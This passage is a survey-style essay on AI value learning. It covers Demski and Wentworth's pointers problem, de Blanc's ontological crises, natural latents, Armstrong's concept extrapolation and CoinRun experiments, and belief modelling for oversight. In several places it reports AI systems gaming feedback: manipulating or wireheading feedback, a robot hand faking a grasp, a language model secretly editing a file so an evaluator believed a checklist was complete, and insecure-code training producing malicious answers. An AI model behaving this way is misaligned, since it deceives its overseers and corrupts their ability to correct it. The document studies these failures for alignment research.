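Discussions of Wentworth's post tended to mix up different difficulties, so Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separated them in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Wentworth had borrowed the word "pointers" from Demski's earlier posts. These difficulties all matter because of Goodhart's law, which Demski takes to mean that an approximate description of what people value is almost never good enough once a system optimises it.

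| Problem | Why it arises |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't examine a whole world, so someone must define what a fuller evaluation by them would be |
| Compressed pointers | Designers can't write out all human values, so they must direct a system towards them with little information |
| Identifiability | Many combinations of values, beliefs and biases fit the same behaviour |
| Ontology mismatch | People express their values in terms that the AI's model may lack |
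| Wireheading and manipulation | A system may find it easier to change its feedback, or people's values, than to satisfy them |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about identifiability, and the child who asks whichever parent will say "banker" illustrates manipulation. The hidden genocide is mostly a problem of amplified values, since the person would rank the worlds correctly if they could take in all the facts. More facts would not help with the ghosts, which are an example of ontology mismatch. Demski thinks Wentworth's post was mainly about ontology mismatch, and that its new contribution was to explain the mismatch by claiming that human values depend on latent variables.

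### Depression as a latent variable

Demski's example of a mismatch is depression. Low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, trouble concentrating and loss of appetite tend to occur together. One model links every pair directly, which takes ten links. Another adds a sixth variable, "depression", and connects it to each of the other five, which takes only five links. People usually talk as though the second model were right, but Demski notes that many psychologists regard depression as a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce each other, as when poor sleep causes tiredness, which makes it hard to concentrate.

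A brain might well adopt the model with five links because it is simpler and quicker to use, whether or not depression exists as a separate thing. Statisticians have long worried about this habit. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who in 1984 described how researchers name the factors they extract from test results and then treat them as real. Everitt considered "verbal ability" shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, though he thought such variables could still be very useful to a scientist with a theory.

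Treating a useful summary as a real thing is a scientific mistake, and it causes a further problem for preference learning because people also attach value to the summary. For example, they want depression to go away. Suppose people could think of depression only as a single thing, while an AI had a detailed model of the linked symptoms but no single variable for depression. The AI ought to be better than people at treating depression, even though its model has nothing by that name. According to Demski, the AI should not aim to convince people that depression has been cured, nor should it fall back on the crude human model, since it would then give poor treatment.

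### Translating, or earning trust

Wentworth proposes treating the two models as languages, finding the most faithful translation between them, and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure instead of acting on the best of several bad ones. He also sees no strong reason for the person being helped to want a translation.

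So Demski takes that person's perspective. They can't understand the AI's model of depression, but they can watch the AI work and look at how its designers built it. From this they can form beliefs about whether it is reducing depression and whether it is trying to fool them. Demski thinks they need to believe that the AI's estimate of how depressed someone is will reliably track the true level, rather than their own estimate, which an AI could match by deceiving them.

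People can reasonably believe that someone else judges the things they value better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in psychology and a good grasp of philosophy, and who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. Most of us would trust this person's diagnosis over our own, even if the theory did not include depression as we understand it. Demski therefore wants AIs to pursue people's values using models that, according to people's own beliefs, do well at tracking what they care about. This approach also covers amplified values, since people have reason to trust a fuller evaluation more than their own.

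In a comment on Wentworth's original post, Demski argued that an AI should start from the person's beliefs as well as their values. If an AI thinks the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that opinion, the person has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it knows exactly what they want. If they do trust the way the AI learns, their beliefs commit them to accepting its conclusions, so starting from those beliefs loses nothing. An earlier version of this idea had horrified one reader, because human beliefs are often irrational. Demski explained that he meant the beliefs people would endorse on reflection.

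I find Demski's account of success more convincing than translation alone, because it explains why the house by the well was a bad reading of "is rich" and why a new theory of depression could be a good one. Informed speakers would reject the first and might accept the second. One weakness is that people sometimes trust the wrong expert. In 1750, many patients believed that a doctor who bled them understood fevers better than they did. Asking what they would endorse on reflection helps only if someone can say how they should reflect. The machine must also ground the person's beliefs about whom to trust before it can use them.

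The disagreement with Wentworth is smaller than it looks, since he liked Demski's formulation and had reached a similar one himself. He still expects that a general method for matching variables exists, provided it can report an error when there is no match. If he is right, translation could handle most cases, and people's own standards would determine what to do when it reports an error.

### The ghosts of one's ancestors

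Many readers didn't see why ghosts were a problem, since if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. Demski agrees and makes the example harder. In the new version, a person whose community believes in ghosts tries above all to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and gives this as the reason to be honest, work hard and not murder one's relatives. The person then learns that there are no ghosts.

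A good preference learner can handle even this case if the person's present beliefs and values determine how they would respond to the news that ghosts do not exist. The AI can then infer that response and act on it. The case is difficult when the person would not know what to do and would not trust their own first reaction. They might keep all their values and drop only the explanations that involve ghosts. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts, which would leave them with pleasure, beauty and dancing but little regard for truth or family. Or they might try to work out which values they would have acquired anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. Nothing in their current thinking settles which of these is right, and Demski says that they need philosophical help. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals would record the first reaction, which this person does not trust.

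A commenter on Demski's post replied that very few of a person's values depend on ghosts. When someone learns that there are no ghosts, only those values stop having any effect. The person still protects their family because most of their reasons for doing so never involved ghosts, even if they used to say otherwise. One can imagine a mind whose values nearly all depend on one variable that is about to disappear, but the commenter saw little reason to worry about that case.

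This seems right about most people and ghosts. Many people have lost their religion and still loved their children. It is less reassuring about machines, because a machine's model might lack many ordinary concepts at once. "Family", "person" and "happy" are latent variables too. Someone who stops believing in ghosts can still rely on those concepts, but a machine whose model describes only particles would have none of them.

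Smaller cases can be ambiguous as well. Another commenter considered someone who lights incense for the ghosts. The person insists that it is all for the ghosts, but they may also light it to fit in with their neighbours or because they like the smell. Other motives must help to keep the habit going, and some may deserve to count as values, so an AI that knows there are no ghosts may still have reason to light the incense. Armstrong's treatment of the person who wants to date someone suggests a similar approach, in which the AI drops the mistaken belief and keeps the wishes behind it. That works if the person wants the ghosts to be happy so that the harvest will be good, but if they want it for the ghosts' own sake, there is no further wish for the AI to serve.

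### Carrying a utility function into a new ontology

Almost a decade before Wentworth's post, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the same difficulty within a single agent. Its designers have given it a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which they defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer has a definite meaning. The designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. But they care about the room, and an agent with a goal about its sensory input might tamper with its thermometer.

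De Blanc's solution is a translation from the new ontology O₁ back to the old one O₀. If U gives the utility of every state in O₀, and φ maps the states of O₁ to states of O₀, then

U ∘ φ

gives the utility of every state in O₁. The map may be uncertain. It assigns each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones, so the utility of a new state is a weighted average of old utilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks only at the structure of the two models and ignores what anyone has called the states. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. Start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. If T₀ and T₁ are the effects of an action in the two models, this means that

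φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁.

The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc's program adds up the discrepancies and searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent thinks that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of the search was this map:

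| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end therefore has a utility of 1 in the new model, and every other cell has 0, as most people would expect.

The example is favourable because the agent can recognise the ends of the corridor by sight. Suppose it had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. With the same map, the second cell still has utility 1, but the middle cell now has about 0.5. This might suit an agent that wanted to be fairly central, but if it wanted to be one step from a door at the left end, the middle cell should be worth nothing. The two models have the same structure whatever the agent's reason, so the structure can't determine which answer is right.

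De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and meant it to start a discussion. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the search takes too long for large ones. It also assumes the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which is true when an agent revises its own model of the world but not when a machine adopts a person's values.

A more basic problem is that the method always gives an answer. It maps every new state to a mixture of old ones, so it would treat a world without ghosts as a mixture of worlds with happy and unhappy ghosts, and assign it a utility somewhere in between. A person who has just learned that there are no ghosts might find that absurd. De Blanc recommended studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and Demski's proposal leads to the same question.

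### Concepts that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) later studied when a translation is certain to exist. They begin with Quine's observation that two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal structures. Yet people do understand each other. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which isn't enough to choose among all the things the word might mean, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard it. This suggests that some concepts are much more likely than others to occur in different minds.

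In Wentworth and Lorell's set-up, two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain what they see with different latent variables. Two conditions determine whether one agent's variable must be available to the other.

*Mediation* means that a latent variable Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once someone knows Λ, learning about X₁ gives them no further help in predicting X₂:

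P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias of a loaded die mediates between two sets of rolls because someone who already knows the bias can't learn anything about the second set from the first.

*Redundancy* means that either part is enough on its own to work out the latent variable. In terms of conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains,

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

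where ε is a small allowance for error. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph of it, because any small patch of the frame shows the colour.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas gives the same temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one portion by examining those in a distant portion.

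Their main theorem says that if a latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given Λ, and a latent variable Λ′ is redundant across them, meaning that it can be determined from either one alone, then Λ determines Λ′. Given Λ, the value of Λ′ found from X₁ must be independent of the value found from X₂. Since these are the same value, Λ′ must be independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about it. If the conditions hold with small errors, the remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

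Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a machine. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's latent variables must contain enough information to work it out, however strange they are, as long as they fully explain how the two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, are related. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's mediating variable would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. The guarantee therefore holds only if he can work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

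### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is the mediator, and it satisfies that condition exactly. The winning side in the first batch is nearly redundant, because someone who sees the first batch knows it for certain and someone who sees only the second can nearly always guess it. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty about the winner is 0.058 bits after seeing the second batch, compared with 1 bit before seeing any flips.

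Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in real doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possibilities, and each leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty, so the total is roughly 0.06 bits.

The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias but has seen no flips has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first batch. So if a person cares only about which side wins, and a machine represents only biases, the machine can still infer the winner in almost every case.

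The winning side isn't a natural latent, because it fails the mediation condition, but it doesn't have to be one for this to work. If the first batch contains 900 heads, we should expect about 900 in the second, which we couldn't infer from knowing only that heads won. The bias, rounded to a reasonable precision, comes closer to meeting both conditions because each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a die, and recommend comparing two batches of 500 rolls instead of treating 1,000 rolls as separate observations, since a single roll reveals very little about the bias compared with 500.

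### Human concepts that may not qualify

The theorems allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. This assumption is nearly true of people and machines when the subject is trees or bicycles. It is less plausible for diseases or economies, where people most want a machine's help because it predicts better than they do.

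Depression doesn't fit the conditions well when the two parts of the world are two symptoms. Many people who sleep badly are not depressed, so poor sleep alone doesn't show whether someone is. Mediation also fails if poor sleep directly causes tiredness, because the two would then be related even among people who were equally depressed. Larger batches might help, as they did with the die. Two separate months in someone's life might each be enough to tell whether they have long-term depression, which would make the concept at least roughly redundant.

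Some concepts meet the conditions only in a coarser form. In one informal example, a bathroom's temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goosebumps. Seeing the mirror doesn't help us predict goosebumps if we already know the temperature. Once we have seen the mirror, checking for goosebumps doesn't improve our estimate of the temperature either. But we can't work out the exact temperature from either one, so the temperature is not redundant in the strict sense. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a "stochastic" natural latent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they tried to prove that wherever one of these exists, a strict natural latent exists too. One step was invalid, and they published a new proof in August 2026. In the bathroom, the strict version is probably whether the temperature is one at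 which mirrors fog, and it exists only if goosebumps appear at about the same point. A machine could share that concept with someone and still lack the finer one they use when they want the room at 21 degrees.

The guarantee also covers only the information in a concept. "There is a rabbit" and "there is an attached rabbit part" are true in the same situations, so each determines the other and the theorem treats them as equivalent. It also treats "depressed" and "not depressed" as equivalent, because each determines the other even though they are never true together. A machine's model can therefore contain the right variable without specifying which value of that variable the person wants. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

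The guarantee doesn't cover most of the values that Wentworth used to introduce the pointers problem. A smile can be a grimace, so a stranger's face doesn't determine whether they are happy, and an ordinary person couldn't make two observations that would each show how a missing friend's life has gone. A machine that could examine the stranger's brain might find many separate traces of happiness there, but the person makes no predictions about those traces that the machine could share. Someone who wants to see their sister, and not an exact copy of her, cares about a difference that causal theories of reference can describe but no present observation can reveal. Ghosts that never affect anything can't be observed either. If the person believes that ghosts cause the noises in the attic, and the machine expects those noises only when there are mice, the two disagree about what they will hear.

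## How far can a concept be stretched beyond the cases it was learned from?

Many people prefer natural food. In his research agenda, Armstrong notes that they usually assume such food is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, although "natural" doesn't strictly mean any of these. The preference is easy to satisfy when a food has all three qualities, but some foods don't. Meat grown from animal cells in a factory might be healthy and non-polluting but isn't traditional, while smoked bacon is traditional but not very healthy. A machine that shops for someone who wants natural food has to decide whether such foods count as natural, which the person may never have decided.

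One way to extend the concept is to apply a single precise feature everywhere. "Natural" might then mean "contains nothing made in a factory". This gives clear answers even in strange cases, but the feature may have mattered only because of what usually came with it. Poisonous wild mushrooms would count as natural, for example. The other way is to keep as many of the concept's connotations as possible and drop only those that no longer fit. Factory-grown meat would then count as mostly natural, to a degree that depends on how much the person cares about tradition.

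The choice matters more for a word like "good". A good life is usually pleasant, freely chosen and spent partly with people one loves. Someone who defines "good" as pleasure alone can rank almost any two worlds, but must rank a world of isolated brains in constant bliss very highly. Most people would say that this world had lost nearly everything else they meant by the word. Keeping all the word's connotations avoids that result but gives vaguer answers. It seems the safer default for a preference learner, because people formed their preferences when all those connotations were present.

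Some people do care about only one feature, though. Armstrong's example is an objection to artificial genetic modification. One person with this objection would accept a crop with the same genes if breeders had produced it by selection, because they object only to the laboratory technique. Another is wary of anyone redesigning plants so thoroughly, and would reject both the modified crop and the bred one.

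### Model splintering

In 2020, Armstrong introduced the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down as someone's model of the world changes. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats a litre of any gas at a given temperature and pressure as the same situation. The more accurate van der Waals equation has corrections that differ between gases, so that situation splinters into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Rohin Shah suggested "honour" as an example involving values. People once cared about honour, but the concept has since split into several narrower ones, and it is unclear how the old concern should carry over to them.

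In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. The machine has to notice that a concept has become ambiguous, generate candidate extensions, and choose among them by asking someone or acting cautiously.

Sometimes a concept can be extended to new cases in only one plausible way. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong pointed out that a car in a new colour is obviously still a car. But "temperature" can be extended in two ways, either to the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, or to the feeling of heat that neuroscientists study.

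Armstrong wants researchers to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, instead of treating each model as an approximation to a perfect one that covers every possible universe. People take such steps without a perfect model, starting with firm moral intuitions about familiar cases and revising them when new cases don't fit. His favourite example is the claim in the American Declaration of Independence that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend women to vote, yet he sees a fairly direct path from their words to the suffragettes. The example is persuasive partly because we judge the result by the values it produced. Armstrong accepts that judging whether an extension is good is itself a value judgement, and that the values used to judge it have to be extended too.

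He also separates two kinds of ambiguity. People can correct a machine with more feedback when something is unclear only to the machine, but more feedback won't help when people are torn themselves, so the machine then needs some other way to proceed.

One commenter thought that "splintering" covered two events that should be distinguished because designers would prevent them in different ways. In the first, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs misclassifies a white cat, although its model hasn't changed. In the second, the system revises its own model and its old goal stops making sense. Armstrong was more interested in what a machine should do once it detects that it may be in an unfamiliar situation, and for that purpose the two cases look much the same.

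### A smile or a red bar

Suppose every picture in a classifier's training set shows either a smiling face with a red bar or a frowning face with a blue bar. The labels are "yes" for the first kind and "no" for the second. The classifier can learn to separate them perfectly, but nothing in the pictures settles whether "yes" refers to the smile or the bar. Four rules fit the training set:

| Picture | Smile | Red bar | Smile or red bar | Smile and red bar |
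|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, red bar | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frown, blue bar | no | no | no | no |
| Smile, blue bar | yes | no | yes | no |
| Frown, red bar | no | yes | yes | no |

Someone who calls food natural only if it is both healthy and traditional is using a rule like the fourth, so the last two rules are less contrived than they may look. A "yes" to a smile with a blue bar excludes the second and fourth rules, but excluding the third takes another question, about a frown with a red bar. A machine choosing between only the first two rules would need just one question.

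The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of connotations. "Natural" has three, which can be present or absent in eight combinations. If someone has only encountered food with all three or none, six combinations remain open, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit their experience. Each answer about a new combination halves that number, so a machine that ruled out none of them in advance would need six answers to identify the person's rule.

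A real image contains far more than two or three features. Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. For a computer, each curve of each digit is a feature that could separate the pictures. If the machine is later given many pictures of a zero above a one, it has reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate candidates for what the labels refer to. If it is given digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should consider the halves instead. Unlabelled pictures can therefore show which features vary independently, but a person still has to say which one the labels refer to.

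### What Armstrong's group tested

In 2022, Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong then worked, released a test of this kind called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A second, unlabelled set also includes mismatched pictures, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabelled pictures are mismatched. The score is an average over equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word. Even a poor algorithm can score 75%. For example, if both classifiers go by the words, one is always right and the other is right half the time.

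The task gets harder as mismatched pictures become rarer. An earlier method, DivDis, worked best when mismatched pictures made up about half of the unlabelled set. The company's method scored 92.5% when they made up 10% of the set, and the best average over rates from 0% to 30% was 90.3%. One reader objected that this was closer to sorting pictures into four groups than to coping with an unfamiliar situation, and that preparing for every possible split might take many more than two classifiers. The objection seems fair, because the designers had decided in advance that there were two features to find. The designers hoped eventually to need only a single ambiguous image, or one that the system had merely predicted.

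In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated a probably untrue story about a military program that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained a classifier on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests. It separated these perfectly but failed on pictures where brightness was a less reliable guide. Their algorithm produced a second hypothesis about the labels. A person could tell which hypothesis was about tanks by looking at only the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most. The post gives no accuracy figures.

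The group's most detailed experiment used a video game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that if the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent may learn to go right and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define this failure using two reward functions. R is the intended one, which rewards getting the coin, and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The agent's policy π misgeneralises if

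in training: π ≈ best policy for R′ ≈ best policy for R,

in new levels: π ≈ best policy for R′, which differs from the best policy for R.

The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Their own agent had the same kind of training, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording the first 50 steps of each and receiving no rewards. From these recordings the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to R′ and R. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. Another version could show a person one image of success under each candidate, ask which was right, and then train for 100,000 more steps on the one the person chose. They tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels and compared them with a simple program that always moves right.

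| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| Asks one question | 71.70% |

The standard agent did hardly better than the program that always moves right. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the agent that had asked a person went back for the coin. One answer from a person therefore helped a good deal, although this agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised in the new kind of level, which may explain part of the difference. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how much the game's simplicity helped it produce its two candidates.

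An easier remedy for CoinRun is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. But this works only if designers know which feature to vary. For "natural" or "good", they would have to foresee which connotations future technology will separate.

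### Ambiguous training in language models

Later experiments found similar ambiguities in much larger systems. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. The same code did not have this effect when users in the training examples said it was for a computer security class. Later that year, Betley's group trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In each case, the training examples fitted both a narrow habit and a much broader character, and the model acquired the broader one. Mentioning the security class excluded one of the explanations, much as the single answer did in CoinRun.

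In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved and proposes a small research team to work on it. He thinks language models are already good at weighing concepts against each other, but bad at noticing when a description leaves out the concept that matters. His evidence adapts the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong asked one of Anthropic's Claude models about someone who grabs a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and says that he isn't a real human. Claude mentioned the story about Plato but never asked whether the fellow might be a chicken. This is weak evidence, since it is one prompt, Armstrong admits the wording was misleading, and most people would probably also assume the fellow was human. Betley's experiments are a better reason to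 think that ordinary training does not settle how a model will generalise.

### Choosing by caution

When nobody is available to ask, or nobody knows the answer, Armstrong suggests that a machine should give each candidate some of what it calls for. One method is to add the logarithms of the candidates' scores. Suppose a machine manages 10 hectares for someone who wants natural food. One reading of "natural" gives 3 points for each hectare of traditional crops, and another gives 2 points for each hectare of especially healthy ones. If *a* and *b* are the areas of each, maximising 3*a* + 2*b* devotes all 10 hectares to the traditional crops. Maximising

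log(3*a*) + log(2*b*)

gives each kind 5 hectares, because a logarithm falls steeply as either score approaches zero. The prudent CoinRun agent could make do with a plain average because it could often reach both the coin and the end of the level.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, described a case where no compromise between rules is possible. Someone has always wanted a high bank balance, which fits both the rule "high is good" and the rule "high is good until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and then low is good". At that length, the two rules become exact opposites. Armstrong agreed that cautious combination fails for opposites, and called the method a placeholder for a better one. He would ignore rules that, like the invented colour "grue", reverse for no apparent reason, unless there was some advance sign of the reversal, such as a plan to cash out at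 that point.

This is sensible, but the machine needs a way to identify which changes count as a reason. Filan compared the longer blockchain, which hardly anyone cares about, with a change that switched off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong accepted that we use human judgement to tell that only the second matters. He suggested looking for the values behind the bank balance, such as what the person wants to do with the money, which presumably don't involve the blockchain.

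### Positive conscious experience

Armstrong believes that extending concepts could solve part of the grounding problem. If an AI learns about happiness from videos of happy people, the explanation that best fits its training is that the goal is to produce more such videos. But he expects the next-best explanation to be that "there are real people out there who are sometimes happy", far ahead of any that involves share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can describe the first explanation well enough to rule it out, they may be left with roughly what they wanted. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but has not proved it.

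Even if he is right, his claim covers only minds like those in the videos. Wei Dai asked in a comment how Armstrong's agenda could extend a preference for positive conscious experiences. That is harder than generalizing a fear of being mugged, which extends fairly naturally to violence and theft, because this preference has to apply to any physical system.

The familiar examples of happy minds are people and animals, which have nerve cells, bodies, recognisable behaviour and a shared evolutionary history. A computer program that described its own joy would have only some of these features. One or two questions were enough to settle the smile and red bar cases because somebody knew what the labels meant. Here, anyone the machine asked could only guess, because nobody knows which of these features consciousness depends on. Caution doesn't help much either, since a machine that shared its resources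 equally between people and programs might give half of them to things that feel nothing.

Dai suggested studying how people approach such questions. They use philosophical reasoning to try to work out what they really mean by "positive conscious experience". If researchers understood that process better, they might be able to program it or teach it to an AI. Armstrong conceded Dai's point and moved the problem to the grounding step, where he thought the web of connotations in particular should solve it. That doesn't bring a solution any closer, because the web breaks down in these cases.

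His argument for small steps makes the problem somewhat easier, because a machine needs answers only for the systems it will encounter, and people could decide not to build minds whose status is unclear. This doesn't help with insects, which already exist in enormous numbers.

In recent writing, Armstrong gives another reason why values are harder to extend than scientific concepts. Physicists could abandon the ether, the medium that light was once thought to travel through, when a theory without it worked better. A machine might likewise find that it predicts the world best without the concept "human", but its goals would still need something to replace that concept, and no experiment can show whether the replacement is the right one.

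### Terms that carry reasons

Much of preference learning records only which option a person chose. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, says that the probability of choosing an option *c* depends on its expected utility:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)]),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 1 unit of utility, the person chooses it about 73% of the time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such models lose the "thick" meaning of the concepts people use when they decide. Thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "dignified", describe something and evaluate it at the same time. "Good" is thin by comparison, because it evaluates without describing much.

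Two people might turn down a job at a casino, one because the work is exploitative and the other because it is undignified. Their recorded choices would be identical. If a charity then offered them work that involved dressing as a clown, only the second would have the same reason to refuse. A machine could predict this if it had learned the concepts "exploitative" and "undignified", but not if it had learned only that both people ranked the casino job below no job.

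Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to learn what evaluative concepts mean and treat them as inputs to a decision, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Their criticism applies less to Armstrong's approach than to methods that use only behaviour, because a partial preference comes with the mental model behind it. But he loses much of that information when he combines everything into a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent values a person has never traded off against each other.

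They would align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Those standards would need extending too. Armstrong told AXRP that *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, results from stretching the concept of a well-intentioned assistant from humans to superhuman machines.

If concepts include reasons, a machine can use those reasons to predict preferences it has never observed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx notes that people care about much more than they can show in their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that this is possible because values have a rational structure in which some generate others. A machine could then infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, someone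 who objects to casinos because they profit from addiction will probably object to a phone game designed to be addictive, even if they have never heard of one. A simple utility function misses this connection because it scores the casino and the game separately.

This seems a promising way to extend values that serve some further purpose. It helps less with Dai's preference, since someone who values positive experiences for their own sake has no deeper value from which a machine could infer which systems count. The inference also depends on what the person believes. If someone wants natural food only because they think it is healthier, the preference should lapse wherever that belief is false, but a machine without information about that belief will keep buying natural food.

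## Can modelling a person's beliefs show what their feedback was about?

In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and people rated these videos highly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the learning system attributed these high ratings to the wrong thing. The evaluators believed they had seen a grasp, and they were rating that. A system that modelled this belief could attribute the ratings to grasping and train the robot to grasp.

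Feedback is about what the evaluator thinks happened. Lang and Forré mention several later cases in which evaluators were wrong about what happened. One language model secretly edited a file to make an artificial evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist. Other models have led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. A *belief model* is a formal account of what an evaluator giving feedback believes happened, and is meant to separate the evaluator's values from such mistakes.

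### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

Researchers first tried this with people's own choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, noted that standard methods treat mistakes as random noise. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit then seems to want to smoke. Their program instead considers many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience, and works out how likely each is, given what the person did. It models impatience by multiplying a reward that is d steps away by

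1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures how heavily the person discounts the future. If k is 1 and each step is a day, the person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or they may have wanted the café all along and avoided the shorter route because it passes a doughnut shop. The program keeps both explanations. It infers that the person likes noodles if they probably thought the noodle shop was open, but their route isn't evidence about noodles either way if they knew the shop was closed.

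To compare the program with human judges, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk and 31 others to explain one in which the person heads for the café but stops for a doughnut. In both cases, people's three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three. Another 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 59%. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split, but they clearly weren't just counting choices.

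The program's inferences match people's partly because its designers specified which mistakes to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Matching human judges also can't show that the judges were right about what the person wanted.

### Features, beliefs and ratings

Lang and Forré apply the same idea to someone who evaluates an AI. In earlier work, Lang and others represented an evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. People don't think that way, so the newer theory uses high-level properties, called features, such as "the hand grasped the ball".

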